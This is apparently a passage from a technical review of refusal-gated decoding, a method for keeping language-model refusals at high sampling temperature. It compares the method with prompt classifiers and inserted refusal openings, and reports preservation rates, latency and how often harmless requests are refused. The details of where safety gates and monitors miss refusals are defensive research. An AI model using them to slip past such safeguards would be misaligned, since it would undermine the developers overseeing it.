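The precision must be at least 0.98, which allows at most one non-refusal for every 49 refusals. If the candidate also appears in the validation responses, it must reach 0.98 there too. The software drops candidates that the base detector already covers. When one candidate extends another, it keeps the shorter one if the shorter one catches the same cases. It ranks the rest mainly by precision and by how many missed refusals each catches, and keeps at most 64.

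No model came close to that limit. The search added 2 openings for Qwen2.5, 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for Qwen3.8, 10 for Gemma-4-E4B, 11 for Qwen3.5, 18 for Gemma-4-12B and 20 for Gemma-4-E2B. Qwen2.5 got the fewest, although the finished list misses more of its refusals than of any other model's. Of the 225 that RGD missed at least once, 206 opened with a deflection or an objection to the request. The search presumably left such openings out because they either vary too much to recur often enough or are too common at the start of ordinary answers.

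The precision test provides weaker evidence for rare openings, because a candidate can pass after appearing in only a few refusals. If it never occurs in the validation responses, it isn't checked again. The labels also come from WildGuard alone, but this seems reasonable because WildGuard agreed with the human majority on 48 of the 50 responses in the annotation check, three more than the full panel of judges.

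### RGD-residual

Most prompts in ordinary use probably don't come close to a refusal, so even a short greedy probe is often unnecessary. RGD-residual avoids it in many cases by first applying a linear readout to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The readout's score determines what happens next:

| Readout score | Action |
|---|---|
| Below the low threshold | Sample at once, with no greedy probe |
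| Between the thresholds | Run ordinary RGD |
| Above the high threshold | Return the greedy response, however it opens |

The low threshold saves time, and the high threshold catches refusals that the list of openings would miss. Scoring a refusal too low is more serious than scoring an ordinary answer too high, because RGD-residual then samples from the prompt without running the text check that could have caught the error. If an ordinary answer scores too high, the user gets the greedy version of that answer.

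Howard and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each model, using the 500 validation prompts. In the first version of the paper, the low threshold was the highest value at which no validation refusals were sent to sampling. In the revised version, the low threshold is 0.0673 for Llama, which sends 275 validation prompts straight to sampling, none of them refusals. For Gemma-4-12B, it is 0.1101, which sends 271 prompts to sampling, including one refusal. The high threshold for Gemma-4-12B is 0.97, which recovers one of the three validation refusals that the text check misses.

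The high threshold was disabled for Llama, so the readout can send a prompt to sampling but cannot trigger a greedy response without the text check. Llama also had the least to gain from a high threshold, because the list of openings misses few of its refusals.

The readout ran live, as part of processing the prompt, only on Llama. For the other six models, the scores were computed beforehand and supplied during the experiment. In a preliminary test, the live decisions all matched those computed in advance, and the scores differed by at most 0.0016. About 91% of the prompts that Llama answers skipped the greedy probe.

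The first version of the paper also tested a variant that used the readout without a text check. This variant refused more harmless requests because nothing corrected the readout's false alarms. RGD-residual still uses the text check to decide all uncertain cases.

### The soft gate

The ordinary gate considers only the most probable token, so it releases a prompt even if a refusal was nearly as likely. Howard and colleagues tested a "soft" gate that also considers the alternatives. When the greedy token is incompatible with every refusal opening, the soft gate adds up the probabilities of the compatible tokens among the $K$ most probable ones:

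$$m = \sum_{a\ \text{compatible}} P(a \mid x, q)$$

If $m$ reaches a threshold $\rho$, the gate replaces the greedy token with the most probable compatible one and continues the probe. It can do this only within the first three tokens. After that, the ordinary rule applies.

Suppose the probe is "I" and the next token is "think" with probability 40%, "cannot" with 8% and "'m" with 4%. The two compatible tokens total 12%. With $\rho = 0.10$, the soft gate discards "think", appends "cannot" and then produces a refusal, although the model was five times as likely to write "think". With $\rho = 0.20$, the gate releases the prompt.

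The example also shows that $m$ can overstate the chance of a refusal. The token "'m" counts as compatible because "I'm" could become "I'm sorry", but it could also become "I'm happy to help".

Howard and colleagues tested three values of $\rho$ on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured label accuracy, the share of prompts on which the system refuses or answers as the benchmark's label requires. At T=2.0 the results were:

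| Benchmark | Ordinary gate | Soft, ρ=0.20 | Soft, ρ=0.10 | Soft, ρ=0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 89.35% | 88.50% | 86.20% | 84.00% |
| XSTest | 90.87% | 89.67% | 88.62% | 87.98% |
| WildJailbreak | 83.80% | 84.44% | 84.92% | 85.28% |

On JailbreakBench, both gates preserved all of Llama's greedy refusals, so all the lost accuracy came from prompts that Llama answers under greedy decoding. At $\rho = 0.05$, the net effect was about 11 more wrong outcomes per 200 prompts. On XSTest, preservation rose only from 99.81% to 99.95%, because the soft gate had very few lost refusals to restore there either.

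WildJailbreak was the exception, with preservation rising from 98.54% to 99.26% at $\rho = 0.05$ and accuracy improving as well. This is probably because Llama refuses fewer of its harmful prompts to begin with. Under greedy decoding, it refuses about 74% of them, compared with 92% on JailbreakBench and 96% on XSTest. Extra refusals from the gate can therefore block many more harmful prompts on WildJailbreak, while on the other two benchmarks they fall mostly on harmless requests.

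The soft gate also needed longer probes on prompts that Llama answers. At $\rho = 0.05$ and T=2.0, the average probe length rose from 1.05–1.37 tokens to 2.90–4.16, depending on the benchmark. Howard and colleagues kept the ordinary gate as the default because the soft gate lowered accuracy on two benchmarks and added computation on all three. The soft gate is also a poor fit for RGD's aim, since it can return a refusal that the model would not have given under greedy decoding.

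## How well does the gate work, and what does it cost?

At T=2.0, RGD preserves an average of 98.3% of greedy refusals, compared with 91.9% for direct sampling, and an ordinary answer takes about 2–4% longer to generate. Most of the refusals it still loses have openings that its list doesn't cover. RGD also answers fewer harmless prompts than either greedy decoding or direct sampling.

### How many refusals survive

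Howard and colleagues tested RGD on the same seven models, 2,650 prompts and ten random seeds as direct sampling. Three of the models show how much the results vary at T=2.0:

| Model | Preserved, direct | Preserved, RGD | Preserved, RGD-residual | Any-of-ten, direct | Any-of-ten, RGD | Any-of-ten, RGD-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.5% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 25.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
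| Gemma-4-E4B | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 38.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

With RGD, the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell by more than 30 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B, but only halved for Qwen2.5. Across all seven models, the share under RGD ranged from 1.52% (Gemma-4-12B) to 11.92% (Qwen2.5).

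The 98.3% average gives the three benchmarks equal weight, which slightly overstates how many refusals RGD keeps overall. About three quarters of the greedy refusals are on WildJailbreak prompts, where RGD does worst (97.3% on average). Across all 8,512 refusals, direct sampling loses about 770 in a typical run and RGD loses about 200.

RGD's results barely depend on temperature. It preserved an average of 98.6% of refusals at T=1.0 and 98.3% at T=2.0. For every model, RGD at T=2.0 preserved more refusals than direct sampling did at T=1.0, and its any-of-ten rate was lower. A developer who added the gate and raised the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 would therefore probably lose fewer refusals than before.

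At T=2.0, RGD preserved more refusals than direct sampling in 207 of the 210 combinations of model, benchmark and seed, and tied in the other three. The ten runs with different seeds mostly repeat the same test, because the gate makes almost the same decisions whatever the seed. The main uncertainty is how the gate would perform on other prompts. Llama, for example, lost none of its 103 refusals on JailbreakBench, but with so few prompts the true loss rate could still be as high as 3%.

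The judges label each distinct response only once, so when RGD returns the same greedy response that they have already labelled a refusal, it automatically counts as preserved. RGD's preservation score therefore depends almost entirely on how many refusals the gate recognises and how many of the others remain refusals under random sampling.

Stopping the probe after a few tokens barely reduces refusal preservation. At T=2.0, the simple version, which generates the full greedy response before checking it, was within about 0.3 points of RGD for every model and benchmark. Both methods use the same list of openings, so they miss almost the same refusals.

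RGD-residual, which adds a linear readout of the model's internal state, preserved 98.1% of refusals on average. It did slightly better than RGD on Qwen3.8 and slightly worse on Llama, where the readout can only send prompts to sampling, not preserve refusals. For Gemma-4-12B, the any-of-ten rate rose from 1.52% to 2.95%. Across all runs, RGD released 715 greedy refusals to sampling at least once, and RGD-residual released another 51 that RGD never released.

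Some of those extra misses probably come from training the readout only on WildJailbreak prompts. On Qwen2.5, RGD-residual preserved a smaller share of refusals than RGD on XSTest (by 1.4 points) but a larger share on WildJailbreak (by 0.4 points). Gemma-4-E4B showed the opposite pattern, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

### The refusals that the gate misses

A refusal that RGD fails to recognise isn't necessarily lost, because the model may refuse again when it samples. For Qwen2.5 at T=2.0, 20.33% of greedy refusals got past the gate, and 20.58% of the samples drawn for those prompts were coherent non-refusals. Multiplying the two gives

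$$0.2033 \times 0.2058 \approx 0.042$$

or about 4.2% of all the samples for refused prompts. The total loss was 4.30%. The difference is about a dozen samples of degenerate or unresolved text, which also count as failures.

Sampling is also more likely to lose the refusals that RGD misses than the others. At T=2.0, direct sampling loses about 9.1% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, counting each refusal equally. RGD samples the missed prompts in the same way, so its 4.30% loss is roughly the part of the 9.1% that comes from those prompts. The missed prompts therefore account for almost half of the losses, although they make up only a fifth of the refusals. Direct sampling fails to produce a refusal about 21% of the time on the missed prompts and about 6% of the time on the rest.

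This makes some sense, since a model's tendency to refuse is probably stronger when it opens with a stock apology than when it opens with a remark about being a helpful assistant. The finding also means that the share of refusals a gate recognises overstates its benefit. Qwen2.5's gate recognises 80% of refusals but prevents only about 53% of the losses.

Llama's gate fails differently. It missed only 28 of 1,110 refusals, but more than 40% of the samples for those 28 prompts did not preserve the refusal. The total loss is only 1.08% because the gate missed so few refusals.

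The table shows how the missed refusals begin. "Missed" counts refusals that RGD released in at least one run at any temperature, and the last column counts all the samples RGD failed to preserve at T=2.0.

| Model | Missed | Deflection | Objection | Explicit refusal | Complies, then refuses | Lost at T=2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 225 of 1,107 | 134 | 72 | 10 | 1 | 4.30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 of 1,280 | 11 | 32 | 42 | 0 | 2.25% |
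| Qwen3.8-27B | 127 of 1,275 | 11 | 49 | 52 | 0 | 3.14% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 100 of 1,313 | 43 | 13 | 26 | 13 | 1.81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 107 of 1,310 | 46 | 11 | 36 | 11 | 3.01% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 30 of 1,117 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 1,110 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 1.08% |

(The openings don't add up to the totals. In 23 cases the live probe differed from the labelled greedy response, and in 29 the response opened as if complying and never explicitly declined. Some of those 29 may not be refusals at all.)

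Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently classified the openings. They agreed on 93.7% of the responses, and one of the human authors settled the other 48.

The best way to reduce missed refusals depends on the model. For Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, explicit refusals are the largest group of misses, and a developer could probably catch some of them by adding phrases such as "No, I cannot" by hand. This would help Qwen2.5 very little, because only 10 of its 225 missed refusals are explicit. Most of the others begin with sentences like "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice", which could also introduce an ordinary answer.

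In only 31 of the 8,512 greedy refusals (0.36%) did the model start to comply before refusing, a pattern that a gate reading only the opening could miss. All but one came from Llama and the two smaller Gemma models. In a typical example, the model offers help with creative writing and then declines to write fake reviews. The refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the response. In 29 of the 31 cases, it came before the model had provided any of the requested content.

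These 31 prompts account for 109 of the 2,003 samples that RGD failed to preserve at T=2.0, or about 5%. Of the 310 samples drawn for them, 104 were coherent non-refusals and the judges rated 31 harmful. Reading further into the greedy response would catch most of these cases, but would also lengthen the probe for every ordinary answer that opens with an offer to help. With so few cases, the extra time is hard to justify for these models.

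### The cost in time

Howard and colleagues measured latency from submitting a request to receiving its last token. They sent requests in batches of 32, using only prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding, and compared the median latency with that of direct sampling on the same type of GPU.

| Method | Median latency, relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|
| RGD | 1.022–1.043 |
| RGD-residual | 1.000–1.005 |
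| Full greedy response first | Nearly 2 |

The ranges are across the seven models. Five of them took about 2% longer with RGD, and the two newer Qwen models took about 4% longer. The number of discarded tokens doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemma-4-12B discarded an average of 3.11 tokens and took about 2% longer, while Qwen3.5 discarded 2.57 and took about 4% longer. Restarting the request presumably also takes time, and more on some models than on others.

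The overhead of 2.2% to 4.3% applies to responses of at most 128 tokens. For a 128-token response, that is about the time the model takes to write three to six tokens. If this delay is fixed, it would add less than 1% to the generation time of a 1,000-token story but perhaps 14% to 28% to that of a 20-token answer. A person would be unlikely to notice it in either case.

A few requests can be much slower than the median, but RGD limits how slow they can get. It never discards a probe that already contains a full opening, so a discarded probe can't be much longer than the longest opening on the list.

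Of the seven RGD-residual timings, only Llama's includes the time needed to compute the readout. The other six show how much faster the system would be if computing the scores took no time. Llama's latency ratio was 1.002, which suggests that the readout would also add little latency for the other models if a developer built it into the server. Extracting the internal states in a separate pass through the model would add much more.

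RGD-residual reduces latency by 2–4% but needs access to the model's activations, a trained readout and changes to the serving software. It also preserves slightly fewer refusals on some models. It might be worthwhile for a service that handles very many requests, but ordinary RGD seems the better default.

### Effects on harmful and harmless prompts

Greedy-refusal preservation counts mistaken refusals too, so Howard and colleagues also scored the responses against the benchmarks' labels. At T=2.0, RGD and RGD-residual refused 0.40 to 10.87 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than direct sampling did, depending on the model and benchmark. They also answered 0.24 to 8.10 points fewer of the harmless prompts.

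Converting the rates for ordinary RGD into numbers of prompts makes the trade-off easier to see. The table adds up the three benchmarks, which contain 1,300 harmful and 1,350 harmless prompts:

| Model | More harmful prompts refused | Fewer harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 126 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 90 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31 | 23 |

For all seven models, the gain in refusals was larger than the loss of answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3.8 has the best ratio of gain to loss. However, direct sampling produced a lot of gibberish with this model, so some of its extra refusals replace gibberish rather than harmful answers. Gemma-4-E4B loses the most answers. On JailbreakBench, it answers 68.5% of the harmless prompts with RGD, compared with 76.6% under direct sampling.

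RGD had a lower answer rate on harmless prompts than both greedy decoding and direct sampling in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Direct sampling overturns some mistaken refusals and introduces others, which partly cancel out. RGD prevents the first but not the second, so mistaken refusals can only accumulate. The same mechanism can raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts above that of greedy decoding, by as much as 2.70 points.

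Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what share of a system's prompts are harmful. Half of the benchmark prompts are harmful, but the share is far smaller in most real services. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were harmful and Gemma-4-E4B behaved as it did on the benchmarks, RGD would refuse about 7 more harmful prompts and answer about 320 fewer harmless ones. The second figure greatly overstates the loss for ordinary traffic, because benchmark designers choose many of the harmless prompts to resemble harmful ones, and a model rarely comes close to refusing a request for a poem. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer should check how often the model refuses harmless requests before adding the gate, since RGD makes those refusals permanent.

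### How reliable are the labels?

The human check of the judge panel matters here mostly because the panel's errors all went in the same direction. All five of its disagreements with the human majority were among the 25 responses it labelled refusals, an error rate of 20% for those labels (95% interval roughly 9% to 39%).

An error rate like this doesn't necessarily exaggerate RGD's benefit. The panel seems most likely to overcount refusals when the wording is indirect, and direct sampling at T=2.0 produces more indirect wording than RGD, which mostly returns greedy responses with standard openings that are easy to label. The panel may therefore make direct sampling look too safe, and the true gap between the methods could be wider. The panel may also have wrongly counted some of the original greedy answers as refusals, in which case neither method had a refusal to preserve on those prompts.

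The check has other limits. The three annotators were all authors of the paper, though they didn't see which model wrote each response. The sample contained ten responses from each of five models and none from Gemma-4-E2B or Gemma-4-12B. It excluded degenerate text, and 36 of the 50 prompts came from WildJailbreak.

The evaluation is also slightly circular, because WildGuard labelled the responses from which RGD learned its refusal openings and is one of the three judges that score the results. If WildGuard consistently misclassified some phrase as a refusal, RGD could learn the phrase and return responses that begin with it, which WildGuard would count as preserved refusals. At least one other judge would have to make the same error to change the score, so the effect is probably small.

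### Does the output stay varied?

RGD aims to keep refusals while preserving the variety of high-temperature text. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models answer under greedy decoding still went to unchanged high-temperature sampling, so responses to them are exactly as varied as under direct sampling. The remaining prompts, at most 1.9%, get a fixed greedy answer with no variety.

Howard and colleagues report no diversity scores for the outputs. They compute several diversity metrics, but only to detect degenerate text. Their results therefore don't show that direct sampling produces more varied responses at T=2.0 than at T=1.0 under their fairly strict truncation rules.

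Other work gives some reason to expect a benefit. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* compared sets of 15 responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that a higher temperature added diversity beyond the gain from having the model think in another language. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) is less encouraging. In conversations between several models, the meaning of the text generally moved further at intermediate temperatures than at zero or the highest setting. This may not apply to single responses, because incoherent text can derail a conversation as it accumulates. The paper also doesn't conclude that raising the temperature generally reduces diversity.

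The diversity scores that Tan and colleagues report for p-less sampling, the rule used for Llama, don't settle the question either. Their metric measures how much a text repeats its own word sequences, not whether ten stories differ from one another. On story prompts, Mistral-7B scored 67.4 with p-less at T=1.0 and 66.8 with greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding gives every user the same story. A better test would draw ten responses per prompt at T=1.0 and at T=2.0, with each model's usual truncation rule, and compare how much the responses differ in meaning at each temperature.

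Phillip Howard, who co-developed p-less, and Allen Roush, who co-developed min-p, also worked on RGD, so the choice of sampler deserves some scrutiny. It probably had little effect on the main comparison, because only Llama used p-less, no model used min-p, and RGD and direct sampling always ran with the same truncation rule. A strict rule like p-less also removes many of the tokens that could derail a refusal, which leaves RGD with less to improve. A top-k cap would probably have prevented most of Llama's gibberish too, and would have made its results easier to compare with the other six models' results.

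The ties matter more for the premise that newer samplers make high temperatures practical, which Howard and colleagues support by citing both samplers. The evidence on quality is modest. A human evaluation by Tan and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B stories sampled with p-less at T=2.0 against ordinary samples at T=1.0. The p-less stories won the majority vote 58.8% of the time. Three of the six annotators were authors, though the other three gave a similar win rate of 54.9%.

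Schaeffer and colleagues read the written comments from the original human study of min-p and found that more participants said they preferred plain temperature sampling than said they preferred min-p. That study also applied temperature after truncation, which is much gentler than the order used in the RGD experiments. Its ratings at T=2.0 and T=3.0 are therefore weak evidence of how readable text would be at T=2.0 in a system like RGD.

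## Would a classifier for harmful prompts do as well?

A classifier that screens prompts can preserve nearly as many refusals as RGD, but it also prevents high-temperature sampling on many prompts that the model would answer. Of the three classifiers that Howard and colleagues tested, the best two preserved about 97% of greedy refusals on average at T=2.0, compared with 98.3% for RGD. RGD's advantage looks smaller when the benchmarks' labels are the standard, because systems with a classifier answer more of the harmless prompts.

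### How the classifiers decide

The classifier reads the prompt before the model responds. If it flags the prompt, the system can either return a fixed refusal or switch to greedy decoding. Otherwise, the model samples as usual. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the fixed refusal "hard gating". Howard and colleagues tested only the switch to greedy decoding. The choice matters most for harmful prompts that the model answers even with greedy decoding, because only a fixed refusal blocks them.

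LlamaGuard-4 is a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The system flags every prompt with the label "unsafe".

Shieldstral-3B, from the French company Mistral, turns moderation into a yes-or-no question. As *Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the input has three parts: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the text itself. The model processes the input once and produces a score for "yes" and a score for "no" as the next token. The safety score is

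$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

and the system flags the prompt if $s$ is above 0.5. A developer can change the policy by rewording the question or the instruction, without retraining.

The truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) doesn't need a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear readout by adding higher powers. Howard and colleagues used a version of order 5. If $z$ is the target model's internal state, the score is

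$$s = b + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

The first two terms are a linear readout. The higher terms include products of different entries of $z$, so the classifier can respond to a combination of signals that mean little separately.

In the original design, the classifier can stop early. It converts the score so far into a probability with the sigmoid function and adds the next term only if that probability is uncertain. Suppose it stops when the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A linear score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, so the classifier flags the prompt immediately. A linear score of 0.4 gives 0.60, so it adds the second-order term. If that term is −3, the probability falls to 0.07 and the classifier lets the prompt through. Oldfield and colleagues found that this procedure performed about as well as the full polynomial, with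 only slightly more computation than a linear readout.

The TPC in the RGD experiments may be weaker than the original. Oldfield and colleagues averaged the internal state over all the prompt's tokens and trained on most of a set of 86,800 examples. Howard and colleagues used only the last token's state and trained on 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the polynomial has about a million weights, which is a lot to fit with 1,000 examples.

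### Refusals kept and answers diverted

The first column of figures below is an average over the seven models and three benchmarks. The other columns give the range across models for non-refusal preservation, which is the share of prompts answered under greedy decoding that stay on normal sampling.

| Method | Refusals preserved, T=2.0 | Non-refusals, JailbreakBench | Non-refusals, XSTest | Non-refusals, WildJailbreak |
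|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 95.3% | 86.5–93.5% | 91.2–96.6% | 93.2–96.5% |
| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 47.4–59.7% | 86.9–93.3% | 80.8–91.7% |
| TPC | 97.3% | 22.7–39.5% | 86.4–99.2% | 79.5–89.0% |
| RGD | 98.3% | 98.7–100% | 98.7–100% | 98.1–99.8% |

RGD preserved the most refusals for six of the seven models. The exception was Qwen2.5, where Shieldstral averaged 97.9%, TPC 97.7% and RGD 96.6%. Qwen2.5 often refuses in words that RGD's list doesn't cover, and a classifier that reads the prompt is unaffected by how the refusal begins.

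The classifiers do worst on JailbreakBench. The routing figures that Howard and colleagues report make it possible to work out how many prompts each classifier flagged:

| Benchmark | Prompts labelled harmful | LlamaGuard-4 | Shieldstral | TPC for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 of 200 | 100 | 152 | 178 |
| XSTest | 200 of 450 | 173 | 196 | 158 |
| WildJailbreak | 1,000 of 2,000 | 628 | 977 | 987 |

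On JailbreakBench, Shieldstral must have flagged at least 52 of the 100 harmless prompts, and TPC at least 78. Each harmless prompt in that benchmark has a harmful counterpart on a similar topic, so a classifier that reacts to the topic will flag both. TPC flagged about the right number of prompts on WildJailbreak, the source of its training data, but too many on JailbreakBench and too few on XSTest. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in readouts trained to detect malicious prompts.

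LlamaGuard-4 has the opposite problem on WildJailbreak, where it flagged only 628 prompts and missed 249 of Llama's 795 greedy refusals (31%). The system still preserved 96.0% of the 795, because Llama refuses most of the missed prompts again when it samples. A classifier can therefore miss many refusals and still score well on preservation.

LlamaGuard-4 can also seem more or less strict depending on the test. Huang and colleagues ran it on about 8,800 prompts from other datasets, and it classified 94.2% of the harmful prompts correctly but only 64.4% of the harmless ones. The harmless set includes prompts with typing errors and questions that a model can't answer, which may have lowered the second figure. A developer should test a classifier on prompts like those their service receives before relying on it.

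### Hardware and delay

LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral each needed a second GPU alongside the one running the target model. LlamaGuard-4 is at least as large as six of the seven models it screened for, so it could easily double the memory a service needs. Shieldstral is much smaller and, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), runs on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory. TPC runs on the same GPU as the target model but needs access to its activations.

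For prompts that the models answer, median latency relative to direct sampling was:

| Method | Relative latency | Second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 1.045–1.187 | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 1.011–1.031 | Yes |
| TPC | 1.006–1.018 | No |
| RGD | 1.022–1.043 | No |

Shieldstral was faster than RGD on every model except Gemma-4-E2B, so RGD's advantage over it is in hardware. LlamaGuard-4 increased response time by the largest percentage for Gemma-4-E2B and the smallest for Qwen3.8, the largest model, because the same screening time is a smaller share of a slower response.

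In these tests, the target model started only after the separate classifiers had finished. Huang and colleagues suggest starting both at once and interrupting the response if the classifier flags the prompt. This would avoid most of the delay for prompts that pass, though the service would still need the extra hardware.

### Should a classifier copy the model?

A system scores well on non-refusal preservation when it makes the same decision as the model's greedy response. RGD uses that response, so it scores well. A classifier loses points whenever it flags a prompt that the model answers, even if the prompt is harmful.

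The effect can be large. Under greedy decoding, Llama answers 1,205 WildJailbreak prompts, of which 263 are labelled harmful. A classifier that matched every label would flag all 263 and score only

$$\frac{1205 - 263}{1205} \approx 78.2\%$$

Shieldstral scored 80.8% on the same prompts. It diverted 232 of the prompts that Llama answers, but all 232 could be harmful, so the score is not evidence that it made mistakes.

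On JailbreakBench, by contrast, the low scores reflect a real weakness. Llama answers 97 of those prompts under greedy decoding, and only eight are labelled harmful. A classifier that matched every label would score 91.8%, but Shieldstral scored 47.4%. It diverted 51 prompts, at least 43 of them harmless.

Howard and colleagues argue that developers set a model's refusal policy through safety training, and that a decoding method should only stop temperature from overriding it. A separate moderation layer can decide which other requests to block, and a service can run both. The opposing view is that the model's refusals under greedy decoding are a poor standard because they include mistakes, and that a classifier can catch harmful requests the model would answer.

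A classifier adds less when its flags overlap more with the model's own refusals. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that the overlap is large. It was also large in this test, where Llama under greedy decoding refused 745 (76%) of the 977 WildJailbreak prompts that Shieldstral flagged. The other 232 are still a substantial number if most of them are harmful.

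Scoring the final responses against the benchmarks' labels avoids assuming that the model's own decisions are correct. The table shows averages over the seven models, with every row except greedy decoding at T=2.0.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused, of 1,300 | Harmless prompts answered, of 1,350 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding for every prompt | 1,081 | 1,215 |
| Direct sampling | 1,036 | 1,205 |
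| LlamaGuard-4 | 1,063 | 1,204 |
| Shieldstral | 1,080 | 1,203 |
| TPC | 1,079 | 1,204 |
| RGD | 1,093 | 1,184 |

RGD refused about 13 more harmful prompts than Shieldstral and answered about 19 fewer harmless ones. By this measure, neither is clearly better on the benchmarks, but Shieldstral would probably be better where harmful prompts are rare.

The classifiers have two advantages on harmless prompts. First, sampling can still turn some mistaken refusals into answers, whereas RGD makes nearly all of them permanent. Second, when a classifier wrongly flags a prompt that the model answers, greedy decoding removes the variety of sampling but still produces the answer, and it prevents sampling from turning that answer into a refusal.

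The labels don't measure variety. Greedy decoding for every prompt does slightly better than all three classifiers on both counts, but it gives the same response each time. If correct refusals and answers were the only goal, there would be no reason to raise the temperature. For someone who wants varied text, the number of ordinary prompts a classifier diverts also matters, and RGD is clearly better on this measure.

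If the system gave a fixed refusal to every prompt the classifier flagged, false alarms would matter much more. Shieldstral flags at least 52 of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts, so the system could answer at most 48. RGD answers between 65.5% and 86.7% of them, depending on the model. But the system could also block far more harmful requests. If nearly all of Shieldstral's 977 flags on WildJailbreak were correct, it would refuse over 95% of the harmful prompts, compared with 75.7% for Llama with RGD. Howard and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, which would give a classifier the best chance to improve on the model's own judgment.

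### Inserting the first words of a refusal

A system can also start the refusal itself and leave the model to finish it. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) combines this with a detector that uses the model's gradients. A gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make a particular response more likely.

The detector pairs the prompt with the response "Sure" and computes the gradient. It uses cosine similarity to compare this gradient with a stored one from known unsafe prompts, looking only at the parts of the model where unsafe prompts have similar gradients and safe prompts don't. It then repeats the test with "Sorry" and flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. The detector needs ten safe and ten unsafe example prompts but no training.

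If the detector flags the prompt, the system inserts one or two refusal tokens, such as the start of "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. The gradients and the inserted tokens don't depend on random sampling, so the response opens as a refusal at any temperature.

The main comparison is with GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses only "Sure":

| Benchmark | False alarms, GradSafe | False alarms, new method | Harmful prompts missed, GradSafe | Harmful prompts missed, new method |
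|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 7.1% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| ToxicChat | 1.6% | 2.5% | 33.6% | 27.3% |

On XSTest, the new method halved the false positives but missed more harmful prompts. On ToxicChat, it missed fewer harmful prompts but produced more false positives. The 52% reduction in false positives that Chiniya and colleagues describe fits only the XSTest result. Adding a second condition cannot increase the number of flags if the first stays the same, so the extra flags on ToxicChat must come from some other difference, such as the thresholds. These results look more like different trade-offs than a clear improvement in detection.

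Chiniya and colleagues describe the main results as averages across model families, but the XSTest figures match those they report for Llama-2-7B alone. The method did worse with some other models. With Qwen3-1.7B, it flagged 8.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts and missed 15.5% of the harmful ones.

The method added 13 to 18 milliseconds, or roughly 15–18%, to the time before the first token. This is surprisingly little, since computing gradients normally takes longer than processing the prompt. A false alarm also has a harsher effect than a switch to greedy decoding. In one example, the system refused to help a user ask a roommate to move out without hurting the roommate's feelings.

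### How much of the refusal must be fixed?

Inserting the opening of a refusal doesn't guarantee the rest, because the model samples everything after it and can still drift into an answer. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, models without safety training usually, but not always, avoided a harmful response after such an opening. A safety-trained model should do better, but a high temperature makes every later token less predictable.

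Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for refusals that the system fixes completely. They normally use a softer method, in which a classifier adds a warning and a short explanation to the prompt and the model decides how to respond. Their theorem covers a version of this method that forces the model to write a set refusal whenever the classifier labels a prompt harmful. If $P_{\text{advice}}$ and $P_{\text{hard}}$ are the response distributions with the warning and with hard gating, then

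$$P_{\text{advice}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{hard}}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt and response. The proof has two cases. If the classifier labels the prompt safe, both systems sample from the same model in the same way. If it labels the prompt harmful, both return the same text. The theorem is nearly true by definition, but it confirms that the refusal doesn't depend on temperature when none of it is sampled. It also can't correct the classifier's mistakes, since both systems use the same labels.

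Huang and colleagues also claim that forcing one key token is enough and that the model can decode freely after it. Their proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that the rest of the refusal follows automatically once the key token is in place, which isn't guaranteed when the model samples at T=2.0.

They also give a bound for the case where the system forces nothing. Let $\kappa$ be the gap between the score of a refusal token and that of its closest rival, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. At T=1, the chance of missing that token is at most

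$$\frac{(|V|-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}{1 + (|V|-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

With 100,000 rival tokens and a gap of 20, this bound is about 0.02%. At T=2 the effective gap is 10, and the bound rises to 82%. The true chance may be far lower, because the bound assumes that every rival is as likely as the most likely one, but the bound no longer offers much assurance. A developer who wants a refusal to hold at high temperature should therefore fix the whole text or decode it greedily, as RGD does.

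## How does gating compare with changing the probabilities or monitoring the text?

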